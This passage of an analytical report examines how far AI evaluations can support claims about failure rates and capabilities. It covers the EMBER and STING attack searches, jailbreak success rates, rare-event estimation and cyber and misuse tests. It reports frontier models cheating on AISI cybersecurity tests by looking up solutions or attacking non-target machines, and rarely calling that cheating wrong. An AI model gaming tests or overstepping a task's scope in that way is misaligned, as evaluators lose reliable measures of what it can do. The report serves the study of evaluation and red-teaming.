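The paper also claims that fixed scripts find few or no failures, which holds for self-affirmation. On inference memory, however, the scripts beat both versions of EMBER on three of the five models, succeeding 35% to 40% of the time compared with 20% to 25% for two-turn EMBER. With 20 dialogues, each script counts for five percentage points, so chance may explain part of this. The scripts succeeded only once on each of the two largest models, where EMBER did better. The results suggest that scripts can still work well on smaller models, so they don't support dropping scripts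 in favour of search.

Search uses fewer queries than offline training, which relied on 140,000 conversations for each target model. Huang and colleagues say EMBER needs "a few thousand queries". Their settings imply at most 1,920 target replies for a full one-turn run on inference memory, 7,008 on self-affirmation and 18,368 on jailbreaking. The jailbreaking figure is more than a few thousand, but the paper counts repeated queries only once, and the search may have succeeded before training ended. Offline training becomes more competitive when a tester has over a hundred objectives, because one trained model can serve them all, while EMBER has to start again for each.

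At the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, 7,008 short queries, each with 200 tokens of input and 128 of output, would cost about $24. If the search started after a 20-turn conversation, with messages of the length assumed earlier, the same number of queries would cost about $340 without caching.

#### Limits of the search

EMBER provides little evidence about long conversations. When the researchers increased the policy's turns from one to three, on one task and one target model, both the success rate and the efficiency fell. Assigning credit is one problem, and they also suspect that the policy prefers direct attacks to ones that begin with a detour. They used two turns in the main experiment because the policy usually played the user for only two turns before it started to write like an assistant, though a larger model might stay in the role for longer. However, on inference memory, the two-turn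 version beat the one-turn version on all five models.

The search also tends to find one failure and repeat it. In every message that the one-turn policy wrote for self-affirmation against Qwen3-8B, the user accuses the model of mixing up two things and demands that it admit the mistake. Against Llama 3.1 8B, every message was a version of "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The high success rate therefore comes with very low coverage. Training several policies, each on a different example, produced more varied patterns, although some of them rarely worked on other questions. Offline training also produced more varied messages.

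The target models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models and cut replies at 128 tokens. Frontier models are more capable and usually have extra safeguards, so the success rates may not apply to them. On self-affirmation, EMBER's score is based on the probability that the target assigns to the words "I made a mistake". Outside testers of a closed model often can't see such probabilities, and would have to rely on a score that shows only whether the attempt worked.

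The judge's errors also matter more in a search than in a fixed test, because the policy will learn to exploit them if that earns a high score. The researchers reduced this risk by using a stronger judge for the final results than for training. When they checked the stronger judge by hand on jailbreaking, 90% of the conversations it had marked as successful were in fact successful.

#### A failure found is not a failure rate

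EMBER's 52% success rate against Qwen3-8B on self-affirmation comes from messages that training had selected because they work. It does not measure how often the model abandons correct answers across all its conversations, or even across those where a user disagrees.

A model's failure rate in real use is a sum over the kinds of conversation that users have:

failure rate = Σ (share of conversations of this kind) × (failure rate within this kind)

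A search program looks for kinds of conversation in which the model often fails, and its score ignores how often those conversations occur. Suppose one user in 2,000 accuses the dinner planner of lying, and the planner abandons a correct cooking time in half of those conversations. This pattern then contributes one failure in 4,000 conversations. A milder failure that occurs in 2% of all conversations would be 80 times as common, but the score wouldn't direct a program that had found the accusation to look for the milder failure.

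The two kinds of test can still support each other. Once a search has found a pattern, a tester with access to logs can estimate how often real users write anything similar. Someone testing a safeguard may not need that estimate, because an attacker who knows the pattern can use it every time.

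## How much does a test with few or no failures prove?

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random from the kind of use she cares about, and none of them fails. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a model that fails in one of every 5,000 conversations on average would pass the same test 82% of the time. But a model that fails in one of every 50 would almost never pass. A test with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above a certain level, and that level is lower when the sample is larger.

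### The bound after zero failures

Let p be the failure rate and N the number of conversations. If the conversations are independent, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all N pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.3%.

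The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible conversation paths, because that number does not appear in this formula. A dinner planner with 10²⁶ possible paths and a menu system with 100 get the same bound from the same number of conversations without a failure. Similarly, a pollster needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one.

Anthropic suggests a minimum of 100 items for a complex multi-turn wellbeing test and 1,000 for a simpler single-turn one. If the items were a random sample of real use and all passed, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be about 3% and 0.3%. The multi-turn test therefore gets the weaker bound, although many models fail more often in multi-turn conversation. Token prices don't justify the smaller minimum, since 900 more 20-turn conversations cost about $900, but someone also has to write and check each new item.

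Public sets of harmful prompts are also too small to rule out rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 attempts would get a clean result by luck 73% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and 59% of the time on AdvBench (520 prompts). A clean result on the largest set in the review, with 2,100 prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate.

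The table shows what lower bounds would cost at the uncached prices worked out earlier, $1 for a 20-turn conversation and $21 for a 100-turn one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Cost at 20 turns | Cost at 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | $6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $63,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $630,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3 million | $63 million |

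Caching would reduce the $63 million to about $8 million. A large developer could afford most of the tests in this table, but few academic groups could afford the one in the last row.

Even a failure rate of one in a million conversations may be too high for a popular product. In 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. If each held one conversation a week, that rate would mean about 900 failures a week.

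### When a few conversations fail

A model's failure rate has to be well below the limit for the model to pass a zero-failure test reliably. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and the model's true failure rate is half that. In a test of 30,000 conversations, it will fail 1.5 times on average and has a 22% chance of passing. With a true rate of one in 100,000, its chance of passing is 74%.

Testers can allow for some failures if they run more conversations. With one failure in N conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/N. With two it is 6.3/N, and with five it is 10.5/N. So 47,000 conversations with one failure give about the same bound as 30,000 with none. The tester needs to fix N in advance, because someone who keeps adding conversations until the bound is low enough no longer has 95% confidence in it.

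Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. Models given one set of instructions failed in 6 of 72 cases, and models without those instructions failed in 1 of 72. If the instructions had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the difference as a hypothesis to test.

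### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of real users do something that the simulated user never does, such as switch languages halfway through. The test doesn't show how often the model fails with those users, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1% even after three million conversations without a failure. After the first few hundred conversations, a tester whose simulated user may be unrealistic will often gain more from improving it than from running more conversations.

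Hostile users weaken the bound further because they choose their conversations. Even an attacker who doesn't know any pattern that works is more likely to succeed with more attempts. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 random attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The judge can also miss failures. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sN). In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) compared their judge models with human annotators. The judge that decided whether the target had done what the attacker wanted caught 94% of the true cases in a sample of 260, which would raise the bound by only about 6%. A judge may do worse on rare and strange failures, but nobody can measure how much worse without examples of them.

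False alarms matter more as the failure rate falls. A judge that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 will produce about 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million. Checking them by hand, at half an hour each, takes 1,500 hours. People make mistakes too. The raters in *PresenceBench* disagreed on one case in 360, which is a very good result but still a much higher rate than one in 10,000.

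### Conversations that share a scenario

Conversations from the same scenario are correlated, like endings that branch from one opening, so they need the same correction. It follows from the variance of the results. Suppose a tester runs each scenario k times. Each result has variance σ², and any two results from the same scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of a scenario's total number of failures is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

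kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Independent results would give only kσ². The factor in brackets, by which the tester divides the number of conversations, is called the *design effect*.

For example, an alignment evaluation with 111 scenarios, each run five times, produces 555 transcripts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 555 transcripts count as only 185 independent ones. If none shows a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, but a tester who overlooked the correlation would report 0.5%.

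Each additional run of the same scenarios helps less. At ρ = 0.5, the 111 scenarios can never count as more than 222 independent conversations, however many times the tester runs them. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is within a scenario, but new scenarios do more to lower the bound.

A test with no failures also gives no estimate of ρ, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests that did find failures. If there is no such value, the cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each scenario once and gives a bound of 2.7% in this example.

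### Failure by turn

If a conversation with no failures so far has a 0.1% chance of failing at each turn, the probability of at least one failure in n turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 2% for 20 turns and 9.5% for 100.

If the chance of failure per turn is constant, long test conversations waste money. Five conversations of 20 turns contain as many turns as one of 100 and cost $5 instead of $21. But suppose the chance is 0.1% for the first 20 turns and then rises to 0.5%. Then 34% of 100-turn conversations would fail, but 20-turn tests couldn't distinguish this case from a constant 0.1% chance, because 2% of 20-turn conversations would fail in both.

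*Time-to-first-failure analysis* shows how the risk changes during a conversation. Medical researchers use the same methods, under the name survival analysis, to study how long patients live after treatment. The main quantity is the *hazard* h(t), the chance of failure at turn t in a conversation that has not failed before. The chance of getting through t turns without a failure is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

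S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method correctly accounts for conversations that end early. Suppose that 100 conversations start and four fail at turn 1, a hazard of 4%. Sixteen users then leave, so 80 conversations reach turn 2, and four of these fail, a hazard of 5%. The estimated chance of getting through both turns without a failure is 0.96 × 0.95, or 91.2%. Counting eight failures in the original 100 conversations would give 92%, but this assumes that none of the 16 conversations that ended early would have failed at turn 2. Statisticians call these conversations *censored* because the tester knows only that they had not failed by the time they ended.

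*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found that the hazard was far from constant. In 84,540 runs, eight models from 2025 or earlier could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end. Taking the small reward counted as failure. The initial failure rate was 6.2%, and if it had stayed constant, 72% of runs would have failed by the last step. The paper reports that 17.6% did (its counts of runs and failures give 16.6%), so the average hazard after the start was below 1% per step.

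The pooled hazard can fall over the course of a task even if no single model becomes steadier. Some of the eight models failed mostly at the beginning, and once the fragile models had dropped out, the remaining runs came mainly from sturdier ones. Testers should therefore estimate the hazard separately for each model, and for each type of scenario if they have enough data.

The content of the conversation also affects the hazard. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-up messages designed to make them change their answers. The risk of a first wrong answer rose sharply when a user message differed abruptly in meaning from the previous one. Unexpectedly, the risk was lower when the total change in meaning across messages was large. The researchers suggest that models adapt. The result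 may also arise because a large total takes several turns to build up, and only conversations without a failure last that long.

Accuracy in SEQUOR fell steadily instead, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the task. No general formula can therefore convert a 20-turn failure rate into a 100-turn one.

### Counting attempts instead of turns

Safeguard testers can apply the same analysis to an attacker's effort. Talokar and colleagues (EPFL and elsewhere, ICML 2026) built STING, an automated test for agents that use tools. It measures time as the number of strategies an attacker has tried, not the number of turns. The attacker gets up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and a request is censored if all ten strategies fail.

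A *discovery curve* then shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one strategy has succeeded after one attempt, two attempts and so on. Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve by adding up its values. Suppose attackers try ten strategies against each of two models and eventually succeed on 30% of requests against both. Against model A, every success comes with the first strategy, so each of the ten values is 0.3 and the total is 3.0. Against model B, each strategy raises the share by three percentage points, so the total is 1.65. The lower total reflects the greater effort it takes to attack model B, even though the final success rate is the same.

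In English, attacks eventually succeeded on 26% to 32% of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% to 87% of those to Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the request hinted at which tools to use. The five models ranked similarly at every budget. Halving the budget to five strategies lowered the average score for completed harmful work by 9.4%, so a shorter test would have found most of the harmful behavior.

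These curves are easier to interpret than a bare success rate because they include the budget. But they don't extend beyond that budget, and a stronger attacker would produce a different curve. The 176 requests are also 44 tasks worded four ways each, so they provide less information than 176 separate tasks would.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

A count of failures doesn't show how close the passing replies came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single test, as will one that does so once in a billion, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is riskier.

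They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the sample. If pₙ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b, where ψₙ = −log(−log pₙ)

They fit the constants a and b to the ten riskiest prompts. Under the formula, log pₙ shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 is above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by another third gives 10^(−2.67), so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed about 0.2%. By the same rule, one in 100,000 should exceed about 1.7%.

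Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked Claude 3 and 3.5 models for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because a developer would underestimate the risk. The method is useful as a warning that a failure may appear after release, but it is too imprecise to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

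The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, and all were for single prompts. To use the method for conversations, a tester would have to run each scenario many times. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each at $1 per run would cost $100,000. The forecasts also assume that future users resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt, and Jones and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

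*Importance sampling* estimates something narrower, the probability of failure on one fixed prompt. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and collects its replies. Each harmful reply is weighted by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. A reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing any such failure.

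The method works badly if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such failures it produces then receive enormous weights, which can make the estimate swing wildly or collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead. They use signals from inside the model to periodically shift sampling towards half-written replies that look more likely to end in failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, nevertheless warn that existing estimators can be biased, or return zero, for the rarest events.

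Importance sampling is harder for conversations because the weight of a path is the product of the weights at every turn. For example, if the weights at different turns are independent and each has a mean and variance of 1, the variance of the product over 20 turns is about a million. Closed models add to the difficulty because outside testers usually can't see the necessary probabilities or make an unsafe version of the model.

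### An older argument about software

Engineers of safety-critical software reached similar limits more than 30 years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight systems allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in about ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would typically take over a million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

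Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a period t₀ without failure should put the chance of a further period t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The formula can be roughly applied to a chatbot by counting conversations instead of hours. After three million test conversations without failure, the chance that the next 900 million contain no failure is 3/903, or about 0.3%.

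Fixing each failure as it appears does not avoid the problem. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a language model can do the same, so earlier clean results do not automatically apply to the new version.

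Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but engineers can test quickly. Chatbots partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. This removes the obstacle of time, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would still take three billion conversations, which would cost $3 billion at $1 each.

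Two replies limit the argument's scope. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their own work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They say that what testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence, and that cheap computing had already made much larger tests possible. They add that in such large tests, the main source of doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding if an output is correct can be trusted. In a chatbot test, the equipment is the simulated user and the procedure is the judge.

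Besides test results, a developer knows how it built the model and how earlier models performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but show that it adds little when the track record is short. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and one starts with no opinion about its success rate, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next one is unsafe. That estimate is optimistic if the new model differs from the old ones in some important way.

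Developers can also gather evidence after release. They might offer a new model to 1% of 900 million weekly users, who would hold three million conversations in less than three days. Grading these with a model, at about four cents per 20-turn conversation, would cost $120,000 instead of the $3 million for simulated conversations. Real conversations would also be a far more representative sample, but the users would suffer any failures they revealed.

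## How far do limited conversation tests weaken claims about capability?

When a tester evaluates a capability rather than measures a failure rate, a single success can settle the question. If a model finds the fault in a long program, and the tester has checked that it did so honestly, then it can do the task. If it fails 50 times, she has learned only that those 50 attempts didn't show the ability. The model might have succeeded with better hints from the engineer or a longer conversation.

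Small samples therefore greatly weaken a claim that a model can't do something, though they have little effect on a claim that it can. Safety decisions often rest on claims that a model can't do something. Developers' safety frameworks require stronger protections for models that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discusses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Opus 5 does, so it applies the protections anyway. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons, and Anthropic has determined that Opus 5 does not. The limits of testing matter much more for the CB-2 decision, because if the tests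 missed an ability, the model would have too little protection.

Successes need checking too. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that wasn't the target. Asking the model is unreliable, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result, which adds to the cost of every claimed success.

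### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the model's true success rate is 30%, k attempts all fail with probability 0.7ᵏ. A tester would therefore miss the ability 70% of the time with one attempt, 34% of the time with three, and 3% of the time with ten. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and if the true rate were 7%, ten attempts would miss the ability nearly half the time.

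The Last Ones is a long network attack task in which the model uses software tools without a user. The calculation also applies to dialogue because it requires only repeated attempts whose outcomes vary by chance. In both, an unlucky early choice can ruin the rest of the attempt. In dialogue the user's messages also vary, so a model can fail in a conversation even though it could have succeeded with a different user.

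In the same round of tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A claim that a model can't do something can therefore go out of date quickly, even when the model keeps the same name. The newer version may have gained the ability through further training, so its success doesn't prove that the April version could have completed Cooling Tower.

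### What a larger budget brings out

More attempts help only if each one has enough resources to succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is nearly 300 times the number the target model handles in the 20-turn example conversation. A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens could have repeated the test many times and seen only failures.

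In mathematics, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved the month before. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, so there is little doubt about whether a success is real. Five models each made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

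Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
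| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so all of them would have counted as failures under the original limit. Epoch still gives Astra's score as 2 of 68 because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. That is the right figure for comparing models on equal terms. The total of five solved problems is a better measure of what Astra can do, and it is a minimum.

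Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions. Some of those failures may have little to do with mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof filled 18 pages but whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The failure of every tested model was therefore a poor guide to which problems would stay unsolved, though these solutions don't show what Astra could have done.

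An *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test shows and what a model can do with more help or resources. AISI measured a large one on its shorter cybersecurity tasks. It estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found no budget at which performance levelled off. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fixed budget can understate their capability by a growing margin. Such gaps have other causes too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on some tasks, changing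 the elicitation made more difference than changing the model version.

These gaps may be smaller in ordinary dialogue. AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. But conversation has its own elicitation gaps. For example, Liu and colleagues improved results by restating a scattered request as one message.

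### Once, or every time

A model that can do a task once may still be unreliable at it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success in all k attempts) = pᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 3 | At least one success in 10 | All 3 succeed | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 97% | 3% | 0.0006% |
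| 60% | 94% | 99.99% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 99.99% | almost 100% | 86% | 60% |

These formulas apply to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into them gives wrong answers. On τ-bench, an average of 60% would predict eight successes in a row on less than 2% of tasks, but the actual figure is 25%. This is because success rates vary between tasks, and an agent that nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others will have many perfect streaks.

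The same variation means that repeated attempts solve fewer additional problems than the average success rate suggests. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the older model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. If every problem had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved, the two runs together would be expected to solve about 11 different problems. They solved eight, because four problems were solved in both runs. A tester should therefore estimate p for each task separately, apply the formula, and only then average over tasks.

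The right measure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a network knows when an attempt has worked and can discard the failures, so the relevant measure is whether at least one attempt succeeds. A patient who asks a chatbot about drug interactions cannot pick the one correct answer out of ten, so the model needs to be right every time.

An attacker also pays for failed attempts. UK AISI describes a measure, proposed by the security company Irregular, that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Astra's 14 successful attempts on the Erdős problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but including the failures raises the cost per success to about $16,000.

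### Scripted conversations about fraud

The fraud tests that AISI built with law enforcement experts show how far a negative result from dialogue can support a claim about capability. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,674 conversations with 14 models. Each conversation had 12 prepared messages, two for each of six stages of a crime, from planning to expansion. One version of the messages stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other gave an innocent-sounding reason.

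GPT-4.1 scored every reply on two six-point scales. On *actionability*, which measures whether a criminal could use the reply straight away, 88.5% of replies scored one or two, meaning a refusal or only generic information. On *information access*, 67.5% scored one or two, meaning a refusal or nothing beyond what a basic web search would find. At the upper end, 5.6% of replies contained material ready for immediate use. The innocent-sounding version raised the average score by 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access.

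The web-search baseline is weaker than it sounds because the scale relied on experts' judgement of what someone could easily find online, and nobody ran the searches. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a comparison with real searches would strengthen their conclusions.

The low scores also reflect both inability and refusal. A version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained to remove its safeguards was among the models with the highest predicted actionability. It averaged 3.26 on the innocent-sounding messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, averaged 1.45. Sonnet presumably could have provided the information but refused. The study is therefore better evidence of what a criminal could get with little effort than of what these models can do.

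Developers can distinguish inability from refusal by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic did this when testing whether Opus 5 could run online influence campaigns. The released version refused the tasks, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version attempted them and performed well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own, which is much better evidence of inability than a refusal.

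The test was also limited in effort. It was static, so nobody rephrased a request after a refusal or followed up a promising answer, and Mai and colleagues tried only simple techniques for getting round safeguards. Replies also varied by chance. One model refused a message in one run and supplied technical details for the same message in another, so a criminal could try again after a refusal. The study reports a narrow 94% interval of 88.3% to 88.7% for the actionability result, but all 20,088 replies answer the same 216 messages, so the interval doesn't cover uncertainty about what criminals would actually write.

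Conditions like these are easily lost. In a summary on AISI's website, Mai and colleagues conclude that "current risks from text-generation models are relatively minimal". The paper limits this finding to people who don't make extensive efforts to get past the safeguards, and the evidence supports only that narrower claim.

### Novices in a laboratory

A study with human participants can measure what a scripted test leaves out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to a group that could use only the internet or a group that could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus.

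Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

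Other measures point to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers chose to run an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial shows how the effect of a model's answer depends on the user, who has to know what to ask, notice when the reply is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than the control group but ordered the right materials about as often. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, which left some of the models' abilities unused. Heavier use didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers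 could check, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

For the same reasons, the trial can't establish the most the models could do. An experienced biologist would ask better questions and spot more of the errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The trial does measure how much these novices gained from those models, so it can support claims about novices that scripted conversations can't.

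### Simulated users who know too little or too much

Using a simulated user costs far less than running a trial with real users, but it can make testers overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. Suppose a test requires the model to find a fault in a program with a user's help. The simulated user omits the error message, runs the wrong file when the model asks for a test, and ends the conversation after four turns. The model fails, and the tester underestimates its ability.

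A simulated user that knows the answer can cause the opposite error by giving away information. It may ask "Have you looked at the date function?" when the fault is there. Even "No, that's wrong" helps the model. If a question has four options, a model with no relevant knowledge has a 25% chance of being right on its first guess. If the user rejects each wrong guess, that chance rises to 75% by the third guess and 100% by the fourth. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* distinguishes between repeated attempts that the model guides itself and attempts that follow feedback about correctness. Conversation tests need the same distinction, because a real user who doesn't know the answer often can't give such feedback.

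A tester can check whether a simulated user is too helpful by pairing it with a much weaker target model. If the weaker model succeeds almost as often as the original, most of the success comes from the simulated user's help. To check whether the simulated user is clumsy, the tester can have a skilled person take over a sample of failed conversations at the point where they went wrong. If many of those conversations then succeed, the original failures are little evidence of what the target model can't do.

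### What makes a negative result stronger

A tester can miss an ability through bad luck or because something blocks it every time. More tests quickly reduce the first risk. If an ability shows on 5% of prompts, 100 independent prompts will all miss it only 0.6% of the time. Most abilities that matter should show far more often than that, because they are useful across many related tasks. A model that can run a fraud, for example, can usually also write persuasive letters and keep track of a cover story. But if the token limit is too low or the model refuses the whole topic, 100 failures share one cause and give little more evidence than a single failure.

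Measuring partial progress helps to distinguish a near miss from inability. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. A tester who counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero for Opus 4.6 and had no warning of Mythos Preview's results. Varying the computation budget also helps testers interpret a score. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, it is a lower bound, but if it has stayed flat over a tenfold increase, more computation alone probably won't reveal much.

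Trends provide a further check, since a model that scores far below its predecessors was probably tested badly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The trend also depends on the token budget, and for recent models it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Trends are even less useful for individual tasks, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of them, depending on the test set.

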